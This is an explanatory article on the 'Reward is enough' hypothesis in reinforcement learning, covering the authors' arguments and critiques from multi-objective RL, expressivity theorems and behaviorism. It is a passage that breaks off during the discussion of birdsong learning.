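# "Reward is enough": the hypothesis that maximizing reward suffices for general intelligence

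## What the 2021 paper claims and how it argues

The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that perception, memory, planning, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve one end, maximizing a reward signal. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, proposed it in *Reward is enough* (2021), an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. All four work in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI that studies how an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Other branches had mostly treated each ability as a separate problem, such as recognizing objects in labeled photographs or parsing sentences. *Reward is enough* proposes that the single problem of maximizing reward covers all of these abilities, and that a good enough solution to it could amount to artificial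 general intelligence, a machine with the flexible competence of a person.

### The reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning divides the world into two systems that take turns. The agent makes decisions. The environment is everything else. At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$, and it may use its whole history in doing so:

$$H_t = O_1, A_1, \dots, O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t \qquad\qquad A_t = \alpha(H_t)$$

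Here $\alpha$ is the agent, a rule that turns histories into actions. The environment $\varepsilon$ then produces the next observation, with some randomness $\eta_t$ thrown in:

$$O_{t+1} = \varepsilon(H_t, A_t, \eta_t)$$

The paper defines the agent in a slightly odd way, as only the part that makes decisions. An animal's eyes, muscles and stomach therefore belong to its environment, along with the weather and all the other animals.

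At each step, the environment also gives the agent a reward $R_t$, a special observation that measures progress towards a goal as a single number (a scalar). The agent must maximize cumulative reward, and Silver and colleagues allow several definitions of this quantity: a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum, in which every step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35 now.

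*Reward is enough* treats maximizing reward as a practical problem. The agent has limited memory, and the world keeps changing while it thinks, so a lion can attack while the agent is still deciding whether to flee. The paper also argues that a single number can represent weighted mixtures of several objectives, attitudes to risk, or a person's thumbs-up. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) disputes that a single number is sufficient.

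### The hypothesis, the conjecture and an older claim

"Reward is enough" claims that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent acting in an environment. To subserve something is to help bring it about.

Sutton had already proposed the similarly named reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose, we can think of it as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish this from the 2021 hypothesis, which takes some reward as given and concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing it. A person could accept either hypothesis and reject the other. For example, someone might think that no single number captures what a good life is, and still expect a machine that pursues only profit to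 become very clever.

The hypothesis does not specify how a reward-maximizer arises. Evolution might produce it, or an engineer might write it by hand. "Reward is enough" also conjectures that powerful RL agents learning in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. This claim is much riskier, because even if the best possible pebble-sorter or stock-trader has to be intelligent, a learner starting from scratch might not become intelligent in any reasonable time.

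"Reward is enough" claims that the abilities associated with intelligence appear as by-products of maximizing rewards that don't refer to them. The paper distinguishes this from the much weaker, empty claim that you can get any behavior out of a maximizer by choosing the right reward, such as one for each grammatical sentence. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the data scientist Herbert Roitblat still called the hypothesis so vague as to be nearly meaningless.

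### Why one reward should need many abilities

"Reward is enough" argues that an agent in a complicated environment needs a range of abilities to collect much reward, so the behavior that collects the most reward there must include those abilities. An observer can then explain each ability by what it adds to the total reward.

The middle step is close to a tautology, because if a high score requires memory, then the highest scorer has memory. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the first step, a factual claim about environments that "Reward is enough" supports mainly with examples.

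"Reward is enough" uses a squirrel as its main example. The agent is the squirrel's brain, and the reward is satiation, or negative hunger. Over a single afternoon the squirrel can do well by eating whatever it finds, but over a year food gets scarce, so it has to store nuts. That requires planning where to put them and remembering where they are. The squirrel also has to tell good nuts from bad ones and get hold of them among leaves and branches, in wind or snow, with a body that ages and gets injured. Because other animals steal, it helps to bluff about where the caches are, which the paper counts as social intelligence. The paper argues that these abilities all serve the single goal of satiation, so memory and bluffing don't need separate rewards.

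"Reward is enough" makes the same argument about a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, perhaps judged by occasional human inspection. To maximize that reward, the robot needs language to predict messes from what people say, and enough social skill to get small children to make less mess.

Silver and colleagues think reward maximization explains more than a list of specialist goals would. Building a classifier to tell crocodiles from logs describes what an ability does, while the reward account also explains that animals have the ability because those without it get eaten. It also accounts for how abilities fit together, which is a persistent problem for researchers who build vision, language and planning as separate modules. The same account covers differences between species, with different rewards in different environments producing echolocation in bats, song in whales and tool use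 in chimpanzees.

The argument depends heavily on the word "maximize", though. Many animals get enough food without planning or bluffing, so the argument supports a need for intelligence only when behavior earns close to the maximum reward.

Hunger is also a convenient reward to pick, since evolution has already attached a clever animal to it. So the authors offer another that nobody would design with intelligence in mind: +1 each time the agent collects a round pebble. At first the agent needs only to recognize pebbles and pick them up. To get more, it must find its way to pebble beaches and understand what waves and tides do to the supply. Vehicles carry more than hands do. People can help, if the agent can persuade them. Eventually it pays to quarry rock and shape new pebbles, to invent better technology for collecting them, and to found a corporation that does nothing else. (The example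 is a near relative of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in AI safety about a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips.)

Collecting pebbles is a trivial goal, so the complexity has to come from the world and from how long the agent adds up its reward. An agent that counted only this afternoon's pebbles would have no reason to set up a corporation. "Reward is enough" concludes that, given a rich world and a long horizon, the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. A squirrel that maximized its survival time or its number of offspring would need much the same perception and dexterity as one that minimized hunger.

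### The seven abilities

"Reward is enough" then makes roughly the same argument under each of seven headings. It takes the usual specialist definition of an ability and argues that an agent maximizing total reward would need a broader version of it.

In discussing knowledge and learning, "Reward is enough" concedes that an agent needs some knowledge from the start, which evolution or a designer must supply. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. But the paper argues that this initial knowledge cannot be most of what the agent needs. A human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, or go blind or deaf. No agent has room for the knowledge that all of those lives would require, so it must learn the part that its own life requires.

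In perception, a reward-maximizing agent has reason to consider how harmful a mistake would be and how much effort it takes to gather information. The usual approach, minimizing errors on a labeled test set, leaves out both. For example, mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous if you are swimming than if you are walking, and even turning your head to check for predators takes time and energy.

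Researchers often define social intelligence through game theory, as an equilibrium from which no player gains by deviating alone. Silver and colleagues instead treat other agents as part of the environment, to be anticipated and influenced. An agent that does this can beat the equilibrium strategy by exploiting opponents who play badly. The philosopher Patricia Churchland told TechTalks, in *DeepMind scientists*, that the paper might be a milestone, but she thought this part focused too much on personal gain, since mammals and birds put themselves in danger for their young. She proposed letting the reward cover "me-and-mine", which she did not consider a major change.

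The paper discusses generalization and imitation more briefly. An animal that eats fruit encounters a new tree every day, perhaps while newly injured or during a drought, and must apply what it learned from the last tree without being told where one task ends and the next begins. A baby watching its mother has no recorded data of her actions, so it must work out for itself how her body maps onto its own and what is worth copying.

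Language was the harder case in 2021 because models trained on another single objective, predicting text, were already doing very well at it, with progress on grammar, summarization, dialogue and much else. "Reward is enough" acknowledges this but argues that prediction leaves out a good part of what language is. People talk while they do things, such as carrying an awkward object together, and they mix words with gestures. They also talk to get results, as when a salesperson learns which phrases sell or a politician learns which ones win votes. What is worth saying depends on the speaker's situation, so a miner needs words about the stability of rock and a farmer needs words about soil. New problems, such as an unfamiliar disease, may call for language that no existing collection of text contains.

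"Reward is enough" treats a sentence as a sequence of actions that influences other agents. Understanding a shout of "danger" saves the agent from harm, and saying "fetch" to a dog brings an object closer. An agent that has to negotiate for its food, or follow complicated directions to it, needs much more language than this. The idea that language serves reward goes back to the behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner, but the paper departs from him by letting the agent build and use internal state. These examples make a fair case that language helps an agent gain reward, but they do not show that an agent without language, rewarded with food, would ever learn it.

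The last ability "Reward is enough" discusses is general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Researchers sometimes formalize this by scoring an agent across many environments. Silver and colleagues think one environment and one reward can be enough to produce general intelligence, if the environment is rich enough. An animal lives in only one world, but to stay fed and reproduce it must pursue varied subgoals such as foraging, fighting and fleeing, each of which involves many smaller problems. Similarly, they suggest, an artificial agent that only has to keep its battery charged might need general intelligence to do it, provided that its stream of experience is varied enough.

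### Evidence from games and robots

The best evidence in the paper comes from the board game Go. Programmers used to divide the game into parts and give each its own method: memorized sequences for openings, pattern recognition for the shapes that stones form, local search for tactics, and combinatorial game theory for endgames. Joining the parts proved very hard. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had one reward, which was 0 until the final move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. By playing against itself, it found new openings and surprising shapes and learned to play safe when ahead, all within one system. The same algorithm learned about king safety and piece mobility when applied to chess.

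The other examples are an agent for Atari video games and a robot arm. The Atari agent saw only the screen and took the score as its reward. It used the same learning procedure for each of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of them, according to results in McGill University's lecture slides, *Reinforcement learning (COMP-579)*. The robot arm was rewarded for successful grips, and it learned to separate objects from a pile, grasp again after a poor grip and track moving objects.

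Silver and colleagues describe all this as "some practical evidence" and admit that the examples are far narrower than anything an animal faces. That seems right. The results show that an agent can develop abilities nobody specified by maximizing a single number. But Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator, an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner, and an unambiguous reward. Success there is weak evidence that nearly any reward would be enough in an open world, which the pebble example requires.

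Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, have since been blunter. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that agents of this type "did not leap the gap" from simulations with one precise reward to an open-ended reality with many ill-defined ones. They note that much of the field turned instead to models trained on human text, which were far more general, but they think the field lost the agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

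### The case against the alternatives

"Reward is enough" also considers whether other single principles could suffice for general intelligence. Learning to predict observations, or to find patterns in them, helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no rule for choosing actions. Supervised learning from human examples gives it the rule of doing what a human would do. The paper objects that this rule cannot serve non-human goals in non-human environments, and that it may limit the agent to behavior people already know.

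"Reward is enough" makes a similar point about offline learning, in which an agent studies a fixed body of data and never acts. Even a huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. An agent that can act can find out where its knowledge is wrong and fix the most pressing gaps first.

"Reward is enough" argues that free-energy minimization, a neuroscience theory on which brains act to reduce surprise, fails because it can't be directed at an arbitrary goal. The theory may therefore miss the skills that particular goals require, such as checkmating an opponent or winning a mate. The paper fits evolution into its own hypothesis by treating reproductive success as one possible reward among many. That reward may explain the brain a baby is born with, while trial-and-error learning within a lifetime helps explain the adult's. Engineers can choose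 other rewards and use faster methods than mutation.

The objection to prediction is weaker than it looks. A model that predicts what a person would do next can act by doing what it predicts. It is then imitating that person, so the dispute is over how far imitation goes, and arguments about squirrels won't settle that. "Reward is enough" accepts that a good agent will predict a great deal, but argues that it does so for the sake of reward.

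### What the authors leave open

Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of how much experience an agent will need. They say the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and its built-in assumptions, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They do not explain how to build the agent, which they say may take algorithms nobody has discovered yet. They also recommend no particular reward or environment, because they think many would work.

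"Reward is enough" answers one worry about learning speed, that a single number per step gives the agent too little to learn from. The agent can also use everything else it observes, and it can learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. Sutton gave a chess illustration in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the Rutgers psychologist Stephen José Hanson. Every reward in a chess game is zero until the end, but a player feels at each move whether things are getting better or worse. That feeling comes from the value function, and the player can learn from each change in it.

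Hanson complained in the same conversation that the paper had nothing on how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton supports using models, but replied that they did not belong there: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He appealed to the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the question of what a system computes, and why, from the question of which algorithm it uses. Reward answers the first question. An agent needs a model to get reward, so reward drives it to build one. Sutton was also fairly relaxed about treating reward as a single number. He called this his "null hypothesis" and meant to keep it for as long as he could.

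This claim is more modest than the title suggests, and it fits the hypothesis better than it fits the whole paper, which also proposes reinforcement learning as the solution. The emphasis had shifted again by 2025, when Silver and Sutton restated the hypothesis in a footnote as the idea that intelligence "can emerge naturally" from maximizing reward. "Emerge" describes something that happens, so this wording is closer to the old conjecture than to the old hypothesis, which used "can be understood as" to offer a way of looking at intelligence.

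A softer version of the hypothesis appeared that winter in a course at McGill University in Montreal. McGill's *Reward is Enough*, the slides for a lecture on the paper, has the subtitle "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough" and presents the idea as a thought experiment. Precup, one of the paper's authors, shared the course's lectures with Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz, and the slides do not name the lecturer. The subtitle therefore may or may not be an author's second thought. According to the slides, the natural world is rich enough for reward to be enough, and perhaps a few simulated environments are too, but most of the environments that RL researchers use are "definitely NOT rich enough".

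## The objection that one number is not enough

"Reward is enough" deals with conflicting goals in one sentence, which says a single number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia and eleven co-authors think this is where the hypothesis is wrong. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, they accept that intelligence serves reward, but they want the reward to be a vector, a list with one number for each objective. A delivery robot would get separate numbers for speed, battery use and safety, and would handle the trade-offs between them explicitly. Researchers call this approach multi-objective reinforcement learning.

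### A compromise that weighted sums miss

Some good compromises don't maximize any weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, or rules for choosing actions. In each episode (one complete run of the task), the first policy scores 10 on one objective and 0 on the other, the second scores 4 on both, and the third scores 0 and 10. The user values an episode by its lower score, as a hiker might judge supplies of food and water. The policies are therefore worth 0, 4 and 0 to the user, who prefers the balanced one.

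A weighted sum, with weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, scores the three policies like this:

$$10w, \qquad 4w + 4(1-w) = 4, \qquad 10(1-w)$$

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so one of the lopsided policies always scores at least 5 and beats the balanced policy, which scores 4.

This rules out weighted sums, but not scalar reward in general. The designer can give the agent no reward until the episode ends, then give it a single reward equal to the smaller of its two totals. The policies now receive 0, 4 and 0, so an agent that maximizes this reward picks the right one.

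The reward then depends on history, whereas most RL algorithms assume a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. Here, a step that adds 1 to the second objective is worth 1 if the totals so far are (3, 1), because it raises the smaller total from 1 to 2, but it is worth nothing if the totals are (1, 3). *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that many algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a plan into the reward now plus the value of what comes later, and that this split no longer works.

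Memory solves this problem, because if the agent can observe its running totals, the latest step contains everything the reward depends on. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call such a running total the agent's "stock", and use it to train a single agent that can finish the Atari game Pong with different scores on request. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) covers a related device, the reward machine, which tracks the stages of a task. In its mining example, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the market if it has already collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. But memory makes learning harder because it increases the number of situations the agent can face. With two totals that can each run from 0 to 10, every situation in the original task becomes 121 situations.

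The three-policy example also relies on judging each episode separately. Suppose instead that a user cares only about averages over many episodes. The agent could toss a coin before each episode and follow the first policy on heads and the third on tails. Its averages would be (5, 5), which beats (4, 4), even though every episode would be worth 0 to the original user. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) contains a similar case, in which the policy with the better average on both objectives scores zero in every episode.

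No reward given within an episode, with or without memory, matches the preferences of the user who cares about averages. If two policies have the same expected reward, tossing a coin to choose between them gives that expected reward too, but this user prefers the coin toss to either policy. The designer would have to treat the whole series of episodes as one long episode.

Which user is more realistic depends on the job. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about that one outcome, while a company that processes videos all day cares about the average. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper that Vamplew co-wrote, describes a job in which several timescales matter at once. Three employees share three tasks involving toxic substances. The most skilled one takes in about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is under the daily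 danger point of 25. Over a 30-day month that adds up to 525, which is over the monthly danger point of 400. The next most skilled employee could fill in on some days, but would take in about 28 units a day, which is over the daily danger point. Mertens and colleagues found that optimizing for single days, for whole months and for the long-run average led to different work schedules.

### What the agent loses when it sees only a total

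Adding objectives together also loses information. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose designers have carefully combined travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use into one reward, and then fuel becomes much more expensive. Suppose the motorway carries a penalty of 5 for time and 3 for fuel, while a back road carries 8 and 1. An agent that has learned only the totals, 8 and 9, prefers the motorway. If the price of fuel doubles, the totals become 11 and 10 and the back road is better, but the agent can't calculate this from the old totals and has to learn again. An agent that has learned the penalties separately can recalculate the totals. If it has also already learned which policies suit different priorities, it can switch at once.

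This is an advantage, but Vamplew and colleagues overstate it when they write that the scalar agent has "no basis for adapting its behaviour". An RL agent observes more than its reward. If the car can observe the fuel price, and prices varied during training, it can learn how they affect its reward. The objection holds for changes that the agent has never experienced or can't observe, such as an owner privately deciding to care more about comfort.

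The two groups also disagree about which kind of reward is the general case. Silver and colleagues set multi-objective learning aside as specialized, because a solution to the general problem would also cover the special ones. Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case. A single number is a list of length one, so a method for lists of rewards can handle it, whereas turning a list into a single number loses information.

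The critics are right about that, but an agent with a list of rewards still has to choose what to do. When one policy is safer and another is faster, the list alone doesn't rank them. The agent needs a utility function, which usually turns the list into a single number, and its designer must decide whether to apply that function to each step, each episode or the average over episodes. Much of the dispute is therefore about when to combine the objectives, and supporters of vector rewards argue that it is better to do so later.

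### Animals with many drives

Evolution might have produced vector rewards if they are useful, and Vamplew and colleagues think it did. Mammals have separate drives for food, water, sex and social contact. Salt alone has several signals, from taste receptors, from sensations as the body takes it in, and from detectors that track its balance in the blood. The drives also work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days.

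Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge some evidence for a single number. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may represent something like a common currency for value. They answer that the relative values of different things change with context. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal, and water to a thirsty one.

A scalar reward for eating can depend on how full the stomach is, because the stomach counts as part of the environment. A single number is therefore compatible with changes in how much an animal values food relative to other things, and a common scale for comparing them is some evidence for a single number. The biology is a stronger objection to the squirrel example, which relies on hunger alone.

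*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses a bacterium to challenge the reward hypothesis, Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximizing a scalar reward. The bacterium is driven to follow chemical trails and to regulate its temperature, acidity and water balance. But these drives all serve one end, surviving long enough to replicate, roughly as Silver and colleagues would predict.

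### The abilities in dispute

Of the seven abilities in "Reward is enough", Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent can develop two (knowledge and learning, and imitation) without vector rewards, though vector rewards might make them easier to acquire. They contest perception, social intelligence, language and generalization. They discuss general intelligence mainly as a matter of safety, arguing that a scalar reward would be dangerous even if it were sufficient.

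Critics argue that looking carefully takes time, and that the best balance between time and accuracy changes. For example, an animal whose eyesight fades with age should flee sooner instead of waiting for a good look. An agent that tracks time and accuracy separately can adjust more easily than one that combines them into a single number.

The critics accept that agents maximizing a scalar reward can develop and use language, but doubt that this accounts for the full range of human speech, in which a person may want to persuade someone today and still have their trust next year. On generalization, they accept that a scalar agent can cope with new situations, but not that it can cope well with new tasks or preferences, as in the case of the car.

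In their argument about social intelligence, they return to the equilibria of game theory. Standard games always have an equilibrium when each player's payoff is a single number, but may have none when payoffs are vectors.

Most of this shows that the abilities involve trade-offs, which Silver and colleagues never denied. A salesperson who wants both a sale now and the customer's trust later could be maximizing a single quantity, such as income over the next ten years. The missing equilibria show that games with vector payoffs are harder to solve, but they don't show that an agent with a scalar reward would be bad at dealing with people.

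Vamplew and colleagues also grant that an agent trained on a scalar reward might develop several internal rewards. They think it is more practical to design in a vector of rewards from the start, and that a vector is typically easier to specify than one number that covers everything. But they concede that these practical advantages are no argument against the hypothesis itself, which is theoretical, and this considerably weakens the claim in their title.

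### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A more exact, mathematical question is which goals a reward can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. Two of those colleagues, Precup and Singh, were also among the four who wrote "Reward is enough".

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" describes a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. Her task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. Each type includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

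In a version of one of their examples, Bob moves between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button. Alice wants him to press red in one room and blue in the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which colour. If a Markov reward makes both of these policies optimal, red and blue must be equally good in the first room, since each belongs to an optimal policy, and the same is true in the second. So pressing red in both rooms is also optimal, which Alice didn't want. A Markov reward also can't express the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, when Bob observes only his position.

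The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a given task and environment or reports that none exists.

How serious this problem is depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if Alice wants one particular policy that takes a fixed action in each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies as Alice would. Training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

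Under this stricter test, Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several average returns only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. Except in trivial cases, such a reward can't reproduce a ranking by the smallest of the returns. It also can't express most instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start".

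### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues treat a goal as preferences over histories and over gambles in which chance decides which history happens. They prove that a Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

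1. Completeness: given any two prospects, you prefer one or find them equally good. You can't decline to compare them.
2. Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
3. Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
4. Continuity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B.
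5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of your preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$, such that you always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility. This already allows a scalar reward that depends on history, where the reward at each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the agent's history so far.

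The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. For a step $t$ and two futures A and B, it requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $t \cdot A$ means the step followed by the future. Rearranging shows that $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ is the same whatever the future A is. It can therefore serve as the reward for the step, $r(t)$, which gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

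This is the familiar form of reward now plus discounted value later.

The user who values each episode by the smaller of its two reward totals satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. This user assigns a value of 0 to both a future that earns (0, 3) and one that earns (3, 0). If a step that earns (1, 0) comes first, the totals become (1, 3) and (4, 0), and the user now prefers the first future. Alice's button task also violates the fifth axiom, and giving the agent a richer state can remove that violation.

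Strict priorities break continuity, which is more serious because memory doesn't help. Suppose a kitchen robot must put a child's safety first and cleanliness second. Continuity requires some gamble between a spotless kitchen and an injured child to be exactly as good as a fairly tidy kitchen. But any chance of injury makes the gamble worse than the fairly tidy kitchen, and with no chance of injury the gamble is just the spotless kitchen, which is better.

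A large penalty only approximates a strict priority. If an injury subtracts a million points of reward and a spotless kitchen earns one point more than a tidy one, the robot will accept any risk of injury below one in a million to get the kitchen spotless.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that "safety first" preferences of this kind need two numbers, the chance of staying safe and the expected reward, compared in that order. This is the strongest case for vector reward, because no scalar reward can represent such preferences. They also acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs may be less common in practice. Strict priority is awkward too, because the robot would give up any amount of cleaning for the tiniest reduction in risk. Where almost every action carries some risk, expected reward would hardly ever affect its choices.

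Bowling and colleagues show that hard limits on averages also violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. A fast trip earns 10 and uses 11 units, a steady trip earns 7 and uses 10, and a slow trip earns 6 and uses 9. The company prefers steady trips to fast ones, because fast ones exceed the limit. But if it mixes each half and half with slow trips, it prefers the mixture with fast trips, which earns 8 on average and just meets the limit, to the mixture with steady trips, which earns only 6.5. Continuity fails as well, because any mixture of steady and fast trips exceeds the limit, so none is exactly as good as a slow trip.

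One response is that rational goals should satisfy the axioms, so these failures don't matter. That is hard to accept for energy limits, which are sensible things to want. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, also question completeness, because some people think values such as happiness and justice can't be compared. They want researchers who use scalar reward to know what they give up and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose abandoning it.

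Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a range of such alternatives. They list several as more expressive than Markov reward: constraints, strict priorities and some logical languages for tasks that unfold over time. But Markov reward is easy to compute with, which probably explains much of its popularity.

### What this means for the 2021 hypothesis

These theorems count against the reward hypothesis, at least in its unrestricted form. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is a different claim, and Bowling and colleagues state that it isn't their focus. For example, counting pebbles satisfies all five axioms, so a Markov reward expresses that goal perfectly. But no theorem about expressing goals can settle whether an agent that pursues pebbles would become intelligent.

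A simple reward can produce the balanced behavior that weighted sums miss. Suppose the figures in the three-policy example are a squirrel's food and water, and its only reward is for staying alive. A squirrel with 10 units of food and no water dies, while one with 4 of each may live. The reward for survival therefore favors balance, although it isn't defined as the smaller of the two amounts. The squirrel's hunger and thirst already reflect its totals, so it doesn't need a separate record of them.

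To refute the 2021 hypothesis, critics would need to identify an ability that agents can develop from several numbers but not from one, even in a rich environment. Vamplew and colleagues offer no experiment that shows this. The closest evidence they cite is that splitting a reward into parts can help an agent learn, particularly when the reward is rare. That matters less for the hypothesis than for the 2021 paper's conjecture about what RL agents will learn in practice, where learning speed is important.

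## The objection that reward explains or builds too little

Another group of critics objects that reward of any kind, including a list of rewards, gives an empty explanation of intelligence or leaves out most of what it takes to build an intelligent agent.

### The charge of emptiness

Roitblat objects in TechTalks that the argument is circular. "Reward is enough" describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximization of reward. Roitblat compares this to the Molière character who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton came close to conceding the point when he told AIhub that anything with a general ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

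The objection works against the claim about intelligence in general, but less well against the claims about particular abilities, because those claims depend on facts about the environment. In a forest with nuts in every season, for example, a squirrel could eat well all year without remembering where it had hidden any.

Roitblat also thinks such explanations are too easy to invent afterwards. He borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who accused their colleagues of assuming that every trait has a purpose. The arches of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice left triangular gaps that someone then decorated, but the architect didn't choose arches to make room for the decoration. An ability could likewise be a side effect of something else. A commenter on an online forum went further and replaced "reward" with "the laws of physics" throughout the paper's argument,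 and the argument seemed to work just as well.

That parody overstates the problem. The laws of physics permit anything an animal could do, whereas the reward account implies that animals shouldn't keep abilities that use a lot of energy and bring them nothing. Glukhov (2022), a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, gives some examples in *Reward is not enough*, while arguing against the reward account. Web-building spiders have poor eyesight but sense vibration well, and some species have lost senses that their ancestors had. Glukhov thinks such trade-offs rule out a single reward, because the benefits and drawbacks of a sense are measured in different units. But the more energy a spider uses on its eyes, the less it has for eggs, so both the benefits and the drawbacks can be measured in number of offspring.

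His argument about people is more persuasive. He compares the hypothesis to *Homo economicus*, the economist's model of a person who rationally pursues wealth. Yet the typical innovator can expect little or no gain, since most of the benefit goes to others, and the typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime in legal work. A defender can answer that these people want recognition or excitement instead of money. But a defender who chooses the reward after seeing the behavior can explain any behavior.

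The linguist Noam Chomsky had made this complaint about Skinner. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that the person was rewarded in the past for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. If the person says "hideous", Skinner has to assume that a different feature was involved. The reward-is-enough hypothesis avoids this problem only where someone can name the reward in advance, as with relieving hunger or winning at chess.

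Glukhov calls the hypothesis a revival of behaviorism, Skinner's school of psychology, which explained behavior by an animal's history of stimuli, responses and reinforcement. "Reward is enough" answers this charge by saying that its agents have internal state, but Glukhov replies that Skinner never denied inner states and merely considered them secondary. He is right about Skinner, but how much weight a theory gives inner states still matters. Sutton told AIhub that reinforcement learning researchers study the algorithms inside the mind, which behaviorists preferred not to discuss. A chess program's value function explains its next move much better than a list of the games it has won.

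The paper also answers that its hypothesis is about abilities nobody rewards directly, such as planning in an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles. This claim has substance, but it relies heavily on the environment. Glukhov points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by weight, with bacteria a distant second, and neither has a brain. A tree and a squirrel in the same forest can both leave offspring, but only the squirrel needs to remember anything. The paper counts the body as part of the environment, so on its terms the two face different environments. That preserves the hypothesis, but reward alone then explains rather little about why the squirrel is intelligent and the tree is not.

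Roitblat's last objection is that reinforcement only selects among actions that already exist. A mouse in a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, the legal moves, a method of searching through those moves and an opponent. Roitblat sees no evidence that it could learn Monopoly.

The objection is weaker if reward can combine an agent's existing actions into new sequences. AlphaZero's surprising openings, for example, consist entirely of legal moves. But reward can reinforce only what the agent tries. If a useful sequence is long and earns no reward until it is complete, the agent may never try it.

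### Evolution, lifetimes and birdsong

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks which process "Reward is enough" is about. If the process is evolution, with reproductive success as the reward, he thinks the claim is trivial, because we already know that evolution produced perception and language. If it is learning within a lifetime, he thinks the claim is mostly false of animals. Brains also learn by predicting sensory input, use several separate training signals, and contain circuits that genes fix in advance.

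His first example is a young bird that has to learn its song. Part of its brain judges how good the song sounds, so the obvious rule is to reward better singing more. But the bird also has to choose between practicing and looking for food, and it needs practice most when it sings badly.

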